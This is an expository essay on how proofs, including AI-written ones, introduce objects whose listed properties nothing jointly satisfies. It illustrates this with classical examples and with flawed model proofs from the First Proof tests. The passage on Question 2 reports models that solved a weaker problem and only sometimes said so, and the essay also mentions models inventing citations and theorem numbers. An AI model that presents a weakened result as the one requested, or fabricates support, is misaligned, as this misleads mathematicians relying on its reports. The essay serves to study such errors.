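# Hallucinated objects and unverified conjunctions of properties in AI-generated mathematical proofs

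## How a proof introduces an object, and why its properties must be checked together

A hallucinated object in a mathematical proof is an object that the proof treats as existing although nothing has all the properties that the proof gives it. It can be a function, a group, a graph, a space, or a number. This usually happens when the writer introduces an object with several properties, each believable and each true of something, but never argues that any single thing has them all. Such a list of properties is an unverified conjunction. It may be harmless, since perhaps an object with all the properties does exist and one more line would have shown it. If no such object exists, the proof establishes nothing, even if every later step is correct.

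Mathematicians have always been able to make this mistake, but it matters more now that language models write proofs, some of them on unsettled questions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents ten results that, according to the company, each resolve or substantially advance a long-standing open problem.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it writes a proof piece by piece. In *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) describe how developers at the time adapted such models to mathematics by training them further on mathematical documents, then on problems with worked solutions. They also call the models "notorious for hallucinating seemingly valid reasoning steps".

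These models mostly write informal proofs, the mixture of prose and symbols found in textbooks and research papers. The symbols alone don't give the full meaning, so the surrounding prose supplies some of it and the reader supplies the rest. A formal proof leaves nothing for the reader to supply. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, in which a formal proof is a sequence of formal statements where every statement B is either an axiom of logic or comes after two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". As far as Nesterov knows, no mathematician has ever tried to submit an article whose proofs strictly follow that system.

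A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. In Lean, the theorem starts as a goal. The user enters a step, Lean replaces the goal with new and ideally simpler ones, and this repeats until no goals remain. An existence claim becomes one of those goals, whereas in an informal proof someone has to notice that the claim is there.

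### Bringing an object into a proof

Proofs introduce objects with phrases like "let X be a ... such that ...". This phrase has two different uses that are written the same way.

The argument "let n be an even number; then n² is even" covers every even number without assuming that any exist. If there were none, the conclusion would apply to nothing, but the reasoning would still be valid.

Now take "let p be a prime greater than n", in the middle of an argument that needs such a p. The writer intends to reason about p and then keep a conclusion in which p no longer appears. This is legitimate only if such a prime exists, so the line rests on an existence claim, a statement that at least one object has the listed properties. The underlying rule of logic is that once you have established that something has property P, you may give one such thing a new name, say c, reason from the fact that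 c has P, and keep any conclusion that does not mention c. A proof that hallucinates an object skips the first step, establishing that something has P.

The most direct way to prove an existence claim is to produce a witness, a specific object shown to have all the properties the claim lists. For "there is a prime between 20 and 25", the witness is 23. For "there is a prime greater than n", it is any prime factor of n! + 1 (the product of the numbers from 1 to n, plus 1), because dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1. Some existence proofs use a counting argument, a known theorem, or a contradiction derived from assuming that no such object exists, without singling out a witness. Any of these methods works as long as the argument covers all the listed properties at once.

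Suppose the writer skips this and the object does not exist. The damage is total, in the sense that anything at all now follows. Let n be an even prime greater than 2. Then:

1. Since n is even, 2 divides n.
2. Since n is prime, its only divisors are 1 and n, so 2 = n.
3. So at least one of the following is true: 2 = n, or 9 is prime.
4. But n is greater than 2, so it is false that 2 = n.
5. Therefore 9 is prime.

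Each of the five steps is valid, and the only error is in the sentence before step 1. Step 3 is valid because if a statement is true, then "that statement or some other one" is also true. The same five steps would prove any other statement in place of "9 is prime", including the Riemann hypothesis or its negation. Logicians call this the principle of explosion, and it holds in the ordinary logic that mathematicians use.

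Real faulty proofs rarely reach a conclusion as obviously false as "9 is prime". More likely, the proof uses one of the object's properties in an early lemma and another three pages later, so the two never appear together. The conclusion may be what the author hoped for, and may even be true, so a sensible conclusion is poor evidence that the object existed.

### Why separate witnesses are not enough

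Properties are jointly satisfiable if a single object has all of them. This does not follow from each property being true of some object. For example, some whole numbers are even and some are odd, but none is both. In symbols, ∃x P(x) and ∃x Q(x) do not together imply ∃x (P(x) ∧ Q(x)), though the reverse implication holds.

With "even" and "odd" the clash is obvious, because one word is the negation of the other. The even prime greater than 2 is a better model of what goes wrong in practice, since no two of its properties clash:

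- 2 is even and prime.
- 4 is even and greater than 2.
- 3 is prime and greater than 2.

Any two of the properties "even", "prime" and "greater than 2" can hold for the same number, but all three cannot, because every even number greater than 2 has 2 as a divisor besides 1 and itself. A careful reader who checked the properties only in pairs would find no conflict.

Checking properties three at a time would catch this case, but no fixed group size is enough in general. For example, suppose the object must be a whole number from 1 to 100, and the properties are "is not 1", "is not 2", and so on up to "is not 100". Any ninety-nine of these properties are satisfied by the number that the remaining one excludes, but no number satisfies all hundred.

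Checking pairs is enough in some special cases. For example, if every two intervals in a finite collection on a line overlap, then all of them share a point. This is the simplest case of Helly's theorem, and a proof can use it only for intervals.

The hundred properties also show that it does not help much for each property to be common. Every one of them holds for 99% of the numbers in question. There is an exact statement of how little the individual frequencies guarantee. Suppose that in some finite collection of objects the first property holds for a fraction p₁, the second for p₂, and so on up to pₖ. Then the fraction that has all k properties is at least

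max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)),

and the frequencies alone give no better guarantee, since for any frequencies there is an arrangement that goes right down to this value. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) attributes the formula to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, in a paper of 1935.

A fraction 1 − p₁ of the objects lack the first property, 1 − p₂ lack the second, and so on, so the fraction lacking at least one property is at most the sum of these fractions. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives the formula. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves a version of the bound in this way, and adds that it becomes an equality when no object lacks more than one property. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) reaches the same bound by adding one property at a time, since a new property with frequency p lowers the fraction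 of objects that have all the properties by at most 1 − p.

So the worst case is the one where each property excludes something different. The numbers from 1 to 6 are enough to see it.

| Number | Greater than 2 | Less than 5 | Neither 3 nor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | yes | no | yes |

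Each property holds for four of the six numbers, or 2/3 of them. The formula gives 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 − 2 = 0, and no row has three yeses, although any two columns both have a yes in two rows. Multiplying the fractions, as if the properties were independent, gives 8/27, which would mean that nearly two of the six numbers have all three properties.

Pairwise independence would not justify the inference either. When two fair coins are tossed, the events "the first coin lands heads", "the second coin lands heads" and "the two coins differ" each have probability 1/2, and any two of them are independent. All three can never happen together, since two heads do not differ. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* shows that for n pairwise independent events, the guaranteed minimum probability that all of them occur is still zero over a wide range of individual probabilities.

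The bound has a useful side as well. If four properties each hold for 80% of a collection, then at least 20% of it has all four, and that is a genuine existence proof even though it names no witness. Combinatorialists argue like this all the time. What they do, and what an unverified conjunction lacks, is add up the exclusions and confirm that something is left over. (The method also needs a finite collection or a probability distribution to measure against. Among all the whole numbers, the even primes are a vanishing fraction, and yet 2 is one.)

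### Properties that come with the definition

In the examples so far, all the properties that matter were written down, but often some are not. For example, a proof might begin "let G be a 3-regular graph on 7 vertices". A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there, and a graph is 3-regular if every vertex has degree 3. Some graphs are 3-regular, such as four vertices with every pair joined, and some have 7 vertices, such as a ring of seven. The two requirements do not obviously conflict.

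No 3-regular graph on 7 vertices exists, because its degrees would sum to 21, and the degrees in every graph sum to an even number. Each edge contributes exactly 2 to the sum, 1 for each of its ends. This constraint follows from the definition of a graph, which the phrase "3-regular on 7 vertices" does not spell out.

In general, an object has endlessly many properties that follow from its definition, and the writer lists only the few that the proof needs. The listed properties must be compatible with one another and with everything that the definition implies, so comparing them only with one another can miss a contradiction. With 8 vertices instead of 7, the degrees of a 3-regular graph sum to 24. The even sum removes one objection but does not prove that such a graph exists. The corners and edges of a cube form one, which proves that it does.

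### How hard the check can be

For most objects in ordinary proofs, the check is easy, and a line or two naming a witness is enough. For some objects it is hard, and there are theorems about how hard it can be.

The simplest setting is propositional logic, where a formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". The formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true. Anyone can check a proposed choice quickly, but finding one can take much longer, since n variables allow 2ⁿ choices. Stephen Cook proved in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently soon after, that this problem is NP-complete, which means that every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly translates into it. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

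First-order logic adds "for every object" and "there is an object", which make it expressive enough for almost all of mathematics. Work that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published in 1936 implies that satisfiability in first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every list of conditions, whether they can all be met together. One can search for a contradiction and a finite example in parallel, and will eventually find either if it exists. If the conditions are consistent but only infinite objects meet them, both searches run for ever.

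These results concern the worst case, and a writer who could have named a witness should still have done so. They explain why no routine procedure can settle every existence claim, and why some short, natural lists of properties have taken so much work. Two examples from combinatorics concern finite objects, so a computer could in principle try every candidate.

A projective plane consists of points and lines such that any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point, with a further condition that excludes trivial cases. If every line has n + 1 points, the plane has order n, and it has n² + n + 1 points and the same number of lines. A plane of order 10 would therefore have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line. These counts are consistent, since 111 points form 6,105 pairs, each line contains 55 of those pairs, and 111 × 55 = 6,105. Planes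 exist for every order that is a power of a prime. A 1949 theorem of Bruck and Ryser excludes order 6 and certain other orders, but it does not exclude order 10.

Computer searches established that there is no projective plane of order 10. *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (Bright, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) recounts the history. In 1974 Carter showed that such a plane, viewed as a table of 0s and 1s, would have to generate one of a few special patterns. A computer search had already eliminated one pattern in 1973, another search eliminated a second in 1986, and Lam, Thiel and Swiercz eliminated the hardest in 1989, using about 27 months on a VAX and about 3 months on a CRAY supercomputer. A companion paper from much the same team, *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020), notes that no theoretical explanation for the plane's nonexistence is known.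 Someone who wrote "let Π be a projective plane of order 10" in 1980 could not have found the mistake by a quick check of the axioms.

Bright and his co-authors redid the search as a propositional satisfiability problem. Each entry of the 111 × 111 table became a variable that is true when the corresponding point lies on the corresponding line. Programs that solve such problems can output certificates for other programs to check, and the certificates for the hardest pattern totaled about 110 tebibytes. The solver also found 24,882 partial tables that met all the conditions of a reduced version of the problem, but none extended to a full plane, so meeting those conditions was not enough to show that a plane exists.

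The repeat search also found errors in the earlier work. Bright and colleagues' counts for an intermediate stage differed from the 1989 counts in 8 of 45 cases (in one, the earlier team had 5,958 configurations and the new search found 8,040), and an independent check from 2011 had a total that matched neither. *A Nonexistence Certificate for Projective Planes of Order Ten* (Bright, Cheung and colleagues, 2019), which covers one of the easier patterns, reported partial planes that earlier searches had missed because of bugs. None of this changed the conclusion, but the 2020 team did not call its result a completely formal proof, because it relied on Carter's theorem, which had no machine-checkable proof.

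With the other example there is no verdict yet. Epoch AI's *The Missing Moore Graph*, an entry in that research organisation's collection of open problems for AI models, asks for a graph that meets four conditions:

1. It has exactly 3,250 vertices.
2. Every vertex has degree 57.
3. Any two vertices without an edge between them have exactly one common neighbour.
4. Any two vertices with an edge between them have no common neighbour.

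This would be the Moore graph of degree 57. A graph of this kind with degree k has k² + 1 vertices; the pentagon (k = 2) and the ten-vertex Petersen graph (k = 3) are examples. For k = 4, it would have 17 vertices. The degrees would sum to 68, which is even, so the test that excluded the 3-regular graph on 7 vertices does not exclude this one. No such graph exists, but proving this takes some algebra.

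Let A be the table with a 1 wherever two vertices are adjacent and a 0 elsewhere. The entries of A² count common neighbours, so the conditions amount to the equation A² + A = (k − 1)I + J, where I is the identity matrix and J has a 1 in every entry. It follows that A has the eigenvalue k once, and that its other eigenvalues are (−1 + s)/2 and (−1 − s)/2, where s = √(4k − 3). Say that these occur a and b times, with a + b = k². No vertex is adjacent to itself, so the diagonal of A is zero, and therefore the eigenvalues add up to zero. That simplifies to

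(a − b)s = k(k − 2).

For k = 4 this becomes (a − b)√13 = 8, which no whole numbers a and b satisfy. When k is above 2, s must be a whole number that divides 15, which leaves only k = 3, 7 and 57. Hoffman and Singleton obtained this list in 1960 and found the graph for k = 7, which has 50 vertices. For k = 57 the equation has the solution a = 1,729 and b = 1,520, so this test does not rule out a graph of that degree.

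Nobody has found the graph or proved that it does not exist. *Classifying K-Geodetic Graphs Via Combinatorial Designs and Distance-regularity* (2026) still lists its existence as unresolved. In *The Moore Graph of Diameter 2 and Degree 57 via Cyclic Derangements*, Smith and Montemanni (2026) say that the question has been open for more than 65 years, and quote an earlier remark by Biggs that "many claims of its non-existence have been made". By their account, none of these claims has proved publishable. They think the evidence strongly suggests that the graph does not exist. Part of that evidence is a computer search for graphs with the right number of vertices and no short cycles, whose best result was 41,391 edges short of the required 92,625. The failed search is only suggestive, since a better algorithm might get further. Although a program could easily check a submitted graph against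 the four conditions, Epoch AI names non-existence as the main risk of setting the problem.

Makhnev (2020), in *Moore graph with parameters (3250,57,0,1) does not exist*, worked with a smaller graph that any Moore graph of degree 57 would have to contain, and argued that the numerical relations it must satisfy have no solution. Faber and Keegan (2022), in *The existence of a Moore graph of degree 57 is still open*, split those relations into independent blocks and found solutions in non-negative whole numbers for every block, so the contradiction seems not to exist. But their solutions do not produce a graph. As with the even prime greater than 2, conditions that can be met separately may not be met together. Each block can have a solution without one graph realising them all, and Faber and Keegan warn that further constraints may link the blocks.

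Mathematicians still prove theorems about this graph, and they are right to do so. *No involutions in the missing Moore graph* (Ishida, 2026) shows that it has no symmetry of order 2, meaning no rearrangement that moves some of its vertices, preserves the edges and undoes itself when repeated. The theorem opens with "Let Γ be a Moore graph of diameter two and degree 57". This use of "let" is harmless because the result concerns any such graph and holds even if there is none. A proof that opened with the same words but ended with a conclusion about prime numbers would need the graph to exist.

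## What counts as a hallucinated object and what is a different error

The words "let Γ be a Moore graph" are harmless in one proof and fatal in another, so the wording alone can't identify the error. A proof contains it when three conditions hold:

1. The proof asserts that an object with certain properties exists, either openly or by introducing one and keeping a conclusion that depends on its existence.
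2. The assertion is load-bearing, which means that the conclusion no longer follows without it.
3. Neither an argument in the proof nor a correct citation shows that the properties are jointly satisfiable.

Ishida's theorem about the symmetries of a Moore graph does not meet the first condition, and an object that appears only in a passing remark does not meet the second. The third condition concerns what is written in the proof, so a proof still meets it if the writer checked the object privately but left out the check.

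### Impossible lists and unproved ones

Every proof that meets the three conditions contains an unverified conjunction. It is a separate matter whether anything has the listed properties. Compare two opening lines:

- "Let n be a square between 50 and 100 that is also a cube."
- "Let n be a square between 50 and 100 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4."

The number 64 fits the first line, since it is 8² and 4³. No number fits the second, because the square of an even number is a multiple of 4 and the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The first line therefore contains an unverified conjunction that happens to be satisfiable, while the second introduces a hallucinated object.

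Both lines leave a proof incomplete because neither gives a reason to believe that n exists. Adding "namely 64" completes the first, but no addition can complete the second because no number has all the listed properties. The writer has to change the list of properties or find a different proof. If the later steps use only the fact that n is a square between 50 and 100, deleting the remainder condition is enough to fix the proof.

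A reader can often be sure that a proof is missing an argument for an object's existence long before anyone knows whether the object exists. For example, nobody yet knows whether a Moore graph of degree 57 exists.

In the nineteenth century, the same style of argument failed in one problem and could be repaired in another. Bernhard Riemann wanted a function that takes given values on the boundary of a region and satisfies Laplace's equation inside it. He took the function with those boundary values that minimizes a certain integral, the energy, because such a function solves the equation. The energy is never negative, so its possible values have a greatest lower bound. Riemann assumed that some function attains this bound, and called this Dirichlet's principle. Diagonal Argument's *Weierstrass's Smackdown of Dirichlet's Principle* (2020) quotes Karl Weierstrass's 1870 objection that the values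 might come arbitrarily close to the bound without reaching it.

Weierstrass backed this up with a different integral,

∫ x² v′(x)² dx, taken from −1 to 1,

over functions v that have a continuous derivative and satisfy v(−1) = −1 and v(1) = 1. Let v stay at −1 until x = −ε, climb in a straight line to 1 at x = ε, and stay there. The slope of the climb is 1/ε, so the integral is 2ε/3, which is as small as you like if ε is small. (Rounding off the two corners, to make the derivative continuous, barely changes this.) But the integral can equal 0 only if the slope is 0 wherever x is not 0. Then v is constant, and a constant function can't go from −1 to 1.

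For Weierstrass's integral, "the function with these end values and the smallest integral" is a hallucinated object. His example showed that Riemann had given no argument that his own function existed, but it did not show that Riemann's function was also a hallucinated object. Other mathematicians found different proofs of the results that had relied on the principle, and in 1899 David Hilbert presented a version of the principle that he could prove.

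### Errors that look similar

Suppose a proof says that 64 is both a square and a cube "by Theorem 4" of a paper that nobody wrote. The citation is invented, but 64 does have both properties, so deleting the reference repairs the proof. *QED* (2026), which describes a system of several AI agents for writing proofs, reports that language models invent theorem numbers and cite real sources for statements that those sources do not contain. An invented citation becomes the error discussed here when it is the only support for an existence claim that the proof depends on, since the third condition requires a correct citation. Graders quoted in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how well automated graders judge university-level proofs, found both fake papers and impossible constructions in answers to the same problem.

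An invented theorem is a result that the writer presents as established although nobody has proved it. For example, a proof might cite a "uniform squares theorem" by which every whole number is a sum of three squares, counting 0 as a square. No such theorem exists, and 7 is a counterexample. A false general lemma differs in that the writer claims to have proved it within the proof itself. For example, someone who finds that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39 may conclude that it is always prime, but at n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41².

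Both of these are claims about every number, and one counterexample disproves them. A false existence claim is harder to refute, since a critic has to exclude every candidate, as with the projective plane of order 10. (An invented theorem can itself be an existence theorem, and then a proof that relies on it has both errors.)

A wrong definition gives an object that exists but is not what the word means. If a writer defines a square as a product of two whole numbers greater than 1, then 6 is a "square" between 5 and 8, but a proof that uses this definition is not about squares. *Lean Atlas* (2026), which presents a tool for people and AI systems that write formal proofs together, uses the term "semantic hallucination" for a related fault, in which the proof assistant accepts a formal statement that does not mean what its author intended.

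When a model silently changes the problem, it typically drops a requirement. For example, if asked for a square that is a sum of two positive squares in two ways, it might offer 50, which equals 1 + 49 and 25 + 25 but is not a square. (A correct answer is 625, which is 25² and equals both 7² + 24² and 15² + 20².) A hallucinated object arises instead when the model keeps every requirement but doesn't check that one object can satisfy them all.

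The last of these cases is often not an error. A proof may state without explanation that the sum of two odd squares is never a square, and an experienced reader will supply the reason (the sum leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4). Few mathematicians would object to an unexplained existence claim such as "let p be a prime greater than n", since everyone in the field knows that there are infinitely many primes. How much a writer may leave out depends on the audience, so the third condition has no exact boundary. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) uses the term "premise smuggling" for non-trivial claims that a model passes off as background knowledge, whether or not they are existence claims.

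### Objects that a proof may legitimately suppose

The usual proof that √2 is irrational begins by supposing that there are whole numbers a and b, with no common factor, such that (a/b)² = 2. No such numbers exist, and the writer proves this by deriving a contradiction from the supposition. The final result does not depend on a and b existing, so the first condition fails.

This protection covers only the object that the writer set out to refute. Here is a "proof" that no positive real number is less than 1. Suppose some are, and let x be the smallest of them. Then x/2 is positive, less than 1, and smaller than x, which is a contradiction. But 1/2 is a positive number less than 1, so the conclusion is false. The contradiction came from assuming a second object, the smallest such number, which does not exist. Choosing a smallest member would have been valid for positive whole numbers, because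 every non-empty collection of them has one. This kind of mistake is hard to see in a long proof by contradiction, because the reader expects a contradiction and may not check where it came from.

Mathematicians also prove conditional theorems about objects whose existence is an open question. A Siegel zero is a hypothetical zero, extremely close to 1, of one of the L-functions used to study how primes are distributed. In 1983 Roger Heath-Brown proved that if there are infinitely many Siegel zeros, then there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. The theorem holds whether or not Siegel zeros exist. If someone presented the same argument without stating the assumption that there are infinitely many Siegel zeros, it would be a claimed proof of the twin prime conjecture that rests on an unverified conjunction.

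The hypothesis of a conditional theorem can turn out to be impossible. Singapore Mathematical Society's *A Vacuous Theorem* (2024) gives an example about matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Let X have more rows than columns, let W be a left inverse of X (so WX is an identity matrix), and let Y be a right inverse (so XY is one). Then

W = W(XY) = (WX)Y = Y,

so the two inverses are equal. The proof is correct, but a matrix with more rows than columns never has a right inverse. This is a vacuous theorem, meaning one whose hypotheses nothing satisfies. It is true and useless, and it does no harm until someone applies it to a matrix that they assume to exist.

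Mathematicians sometimes use an object that they know does not exist. Baez (2020), in *Mathematical Phantoms*, collects objects that do not literally exist but still influence the mathematics around them, such as the field with one element. (By the standard definition, a field has at least two elements.) People who use such an object as a guide to what might be true have not hallucinated it, provided that their proofs do not depend on it.

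### "The" object, one object for every case, and the wrong witness

Writing "the" instead of "a" adds uniqueness to the list of properties the object must have. For example, suppose a proof begins, "Let x be the real number whose square is 9." Since −x also has square 9, and there is only one such number, −x = x. So x = 0, and therefore 0 = 9. Real numbers with square 9 exist, but there are two of them, and the argument relies on there being only one. If the later steps of a proof never use uniqueness, changing "the" to "a" removes the problem, provided that x refers to the same number throughout.

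A harder version concerns the order of "for every" and "there is". In an interview on *Episode 94* of the podcast My Favorite Theorem, the mathematician Jeremy Alm contrasts the statement that every vertex of a graph has a neighbour with the statement that some single vertex is a neighbour of all. In a ring of seven vertices, the first is true and the second is false. Likewise, for every whole number there is a larger prime, but no prime is larger than every whole number.

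The second sentence of each pair requires one object to have a separate property for each case. For the prime, the properties are "greater than 1", "greater than 2", "greater than 3", and so on. For any finite group of these properties, some prime has them all, but no prime has every property on the list. Checking ever larger finite groups would therefore never reveal the problem.

Professional mathematicians missed an error of this kind for fifteen years. For every prime p, there is a whole number x whose eighth power leaves the same remainder as 16 when divided by p. For example, x = 1 works for p = 3 and p = 5, and x = 3 works for p = 7. But no whole number or fraction satisfies x⁸ = 16, so no single number works for every prime.

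In 1933 Wilhelm Grunwald published a theorem that overlooked an exception. It stated that a number system has extensions (larger systems built from it) that behave in prescribed ways at finitely many chosen primes simultaneously. George Whaples published another proof in 1942. In 1948 Shianghao Wang published a counterexample based on the number 16. One consequence is that the rational numbers have no cyclic extension of degree 8 in which 2 remains prime ("cyclic" means that all the symmetries of the extension come from repeating one of them). John Tate, then a student of Emil Artin, recalled that Artin's students had heard one of the proofs in a seminar and had not noticed the error. Anyone who cited Grunwald's theorem in 1940 to obtain that degree 8 extension would have introduced a hallucinated object with a real, published citation.

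Sometimes a suitable object exists, but the writer names the wrong one. A common slip is "let p = n! + 1, which is a prime greater than n". For n = 4 this gives 25, which is not prime. If the rest of the proof needs only a prime greater than n, the writer can repair it in one line by taking p to be a prime factor of n! + 1. If a later step also uses the formula p = n! + 1, then p must be prime and equal to n! + 1, and no such p exists for n = 4. How serious the error is therefore depends on what the rest of the proof uses. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts both cases in a single category, "Invalid Construction".

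### The human precedent and the word "hallucination"

Girolamo Saccheri described the error in his *Logica demonstrativa* (1697), which distinguished definitions that only fix a word's meaning from those that also assert that the thing exists. According to MacTutor's *Giovanni Girolamo Saccheri*, he praised Euclid for defining a square without assuming that any existed until he had proved it, and warned that other authors had reached false proofs by defining something impossible. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Saccheri, (Giovanni) Girolamo* (2008) adds that he worried about "complex" definitions, where one part may be incompatible with another. He criticized Giovanni Borelli, among others, who in 1658 had defined parallels as straight lines that stay the same distance apart.

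Saccheri later needed that same combination himself. In 1733 he tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate by refuting the alternatives. He admitted that he could not refute one of them without proving that a line everywhere equidistant from a straight line is also straight. Euclid's other axioms do not imply this, since such a line is curved in the geometry that Lobachevsky and Bolyai later discovered.

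Physical evidence can mislead people too. Schwarz's *Non-existent mathematical objects* quotes Erik and Martin Demaine on the hypar, a pleated paper model that dates back at least to the Bauhaus in the late 1920s. The Demaines had folded many of them before they and three colleagues proved that no sheet can fold along exactly those creases without stretching. Real paper wrinkles slightly, so the models came close enough to the exact folding to look like examples of it.

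A better-known story is folklore. Computational Complexity's *A Thesis to Forget* (2006) repeats a version from a textbook by Robert Strichartz, who introduces it as a rumour. A student writes a whole thesis on functions that satisfy |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c|x − y|^α for some constants c and α > 1, and an examiner asks about the derivative. Dividing by |x − y| and letting y approach x shows that the derivative is 0 everywhere, so the functions are all constant. In other versions, the thesis is about a class of groups or topological spaces that turns out to be empty.

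Alm's own experience is a documented case similar to the story. The main result of his dissertation had an extra hypothesis, and about four years after he graduated, a Hungarian graduate student proved that the hypothesis holds only in trivial cases. The Universe of Discourse's *Almost-trivial theorems* (2026) presents his account alongside the folklore. Neither case involves a hallucinated object in the sense used here, because the theorems were conditional and remained true, even though they applied to very little.

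"Hallucination" is an awkward name for this mistake because it suggests a fault of perception peculiar to machines, and people make the same mistake. Researchers also use the word for very different things. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses it for any incorrect string that a language-generating algorithm produces, which would include both the false lemma about n² + n + 41 and the impossible square. But the word is already common for invented citations, and an invented object, like an invented citation, is described as confidently as a real one.

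The three conditions apply regardless of who wrote the proof or why, so they cover Riemann's missing minimum as well as a model's missing group, though "hallucination" is not the usual word for Riemann's error. When a reader first finds the gap, "unverified conjunction" is the safer term, because calling the object hallucinated means claiming that nothing has those properties, which needs its own proof.

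## Cases from the First Proof tests, traced to the failing step

The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so that a model can't look up the answer. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, February 2026) presented the first batch of ten questions. Each question came from a contributor's own research and had a proof of roughly five pages or less.

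The team put the questions to two models, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and the contributors commented on the best answers to their own questions. The best answer to Question 10 was correct and more efficient than the contributor's own solution, and the best answer to Question 9 was essentially correct. Most of the other proofs failed, and the contributors identified the failing step in several of them. Because the contributors didn't grade the answers and commented mainly on the best ones, their comments provide examples of errors but can't show how often those errors occur.

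### Neighbourhoods that have to overlap

Question 8, from Mohammed Abouzaid, is about surfaces in four-dimensional space that are built from flat faces, like the surface of a polyhedron. In coordinates x₁, y₁, x₂ and y₂, a surface is Lagrangian if, for every patch, the signed areas of its shadows on the (x₁, y₁)-plane and the (x₂, y₂)-plane add up to zero. The question is whether, when all the faces are Lagrangian and exactly four meet at every vertex, one can always round off the edges and corners while keeping the surface Lagrangian.

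The best two answers both started well. They showed correctly that a smoothing exists near each vertex, using essentially the same linear algebra as Abouzaid's own solution. It remained to smooth the surface along the edges and join the pieces. For this, one answer chose disjoint neighbourhoods of the edges and of the vertices. A neighbourhood of a set is an open region that contains it, so the answer needed two regions U and V such that:

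- U contains every edge.
- V contains every vertex.
- U and V have no point in common.

No such regions exist, because the endpoints of an edge are vertices and therefore lie in both U and V. Any two of the requirements can hold together, but all three can't, just as a number can't be even, prime and greater than 2.

Perhaps "edges" here means edges with a short piece cut off at each end. Those do have neighbourhoods disjoint from V, but then some points of each edge lie in neither region, since a line segment can't be split into two disjoint non-empty open parts. The proof would still have to smooth the surface at those points. On either reading, the difficulty is where a vertex region meets an edge region. The two smoothings have to agree there, which wouldn't need checking if the regions were disjoint.

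Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap before he found it, because the proof changed coordinates to bring the surroundings of each vertex and each edge into a standard position but never discussed whether these choices were compatible. He still had to read the proof carefully to find the line containing the gap.

The other answer failed at a nearby step. It first smoothed the surface near the vertices, then applied a move to the edges that requires the surface near them to have its original shape. The smoothing had already altered that shape, so the proof needed a surface that was both smoothed at its vertices and unchanged along its edges. Abouzaid thinks both proofs can be repaired, but only with long computations involving changes of coordinates.

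### A function that cannot be where the proof needs it

Paul Nelson's Question 2 comes from representation theory, which studies a group through its actions on spaces of functions or vectors. Let Π be a representation of the group of invertible (n + 1) × (n + 1) matrices. Nelson asks whether Π must contain a single function W that works for every suitable representation π of the group of invertible n × n matrices, in the sense that some function V in π makes a certain integral built from W and V finite and nonzero.

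In some attempts, the model chose a W that depended on π, again confusing "for every" with "there is". These attempts solved a weaker problem, which Nelson notes is much easier and has a well-known solution. The model only sometimes acknowledged that the problem it had solved was weaker.

The best attempt, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, got much further. It found a suitable W and, as Nelson's own solution does, reduced the problem to finding a V for which

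∫ V(g) ψ(−Q gₙₙ) dg ≠ 0.

The integral runs over a compact group of n × n matrices. Here gₙₙ is the bottom right entry of g, Q is a scale determined by π, and ψ is a fixed function that turns sums into products and takes values on the unit circle. The factor ψ(−Q gₙₙ) moves around the unit circle as g varies, so the contributions to the integral could cancel. ChatGPT tried to prevent this by choosing V so that the whole integrand is constant wherever it isn't zero. The integral would then equal that constant times a positive volume.

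The V that this argument needs has two properties: it belongs to π, and its values and support (the set where it isn't zero) make the integrand constant. The simplest case shows why they clash. When n = 1, a matrix is a single number, and V has to be a nonzero multiple of a character, which is a function χ with χ(ab) = χ(a)χ(b). Take a character that depends only on the remainder a = 1, 2, 3 or 4 when its argument is divided by 5. The integral is then the average of the four numbers

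V(a) · exp(−2πia/5).

For these four numbers to equal a constant c, we would need V(a) = c · exp(2πia/5). A multiple of a character also satisfies

V(2)V(2) = V(1)V(4),

because both sides contain χ(4) times the same constant. With the proposed V, the left side is c² · exp(8πi/5) and the right side is c² · exp(10πi/5) = c². These agree only if c = 0. The words "wherever it isn't zero" don't help here, because a nonzero multiple of a character is nonzero at all four remainders.

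So the function the proof needed does not exist, but the integral can still be nonzero. The quadratic character χ modulo 5 is 1 at the nonzero squares, 1 and 4, and −1 at 2 and 3. With V = χ, the four terms are as follows.

| a | χ(a) | exp(−2πia/5) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 − 0.951i | 0.309 − 0.951i |
| 2 | −1 | −0.809 − 0.588i | 0.809 + 0.588i |
| 3 | −1 | −0.809 + 0.588i | 0.809 − 0.588i |
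| 4 | 1 | 0.309 + 0.951i | 0.309 + 0.951i |

The four products are all different, so the integrand is not constant. Their imaginary parts cancel and their real parts add up to √5. In this case the statement ChatGPT was trying to prove is true, although the reason it gave is false. A reader who tested the claim by computing the integral would have found no error.

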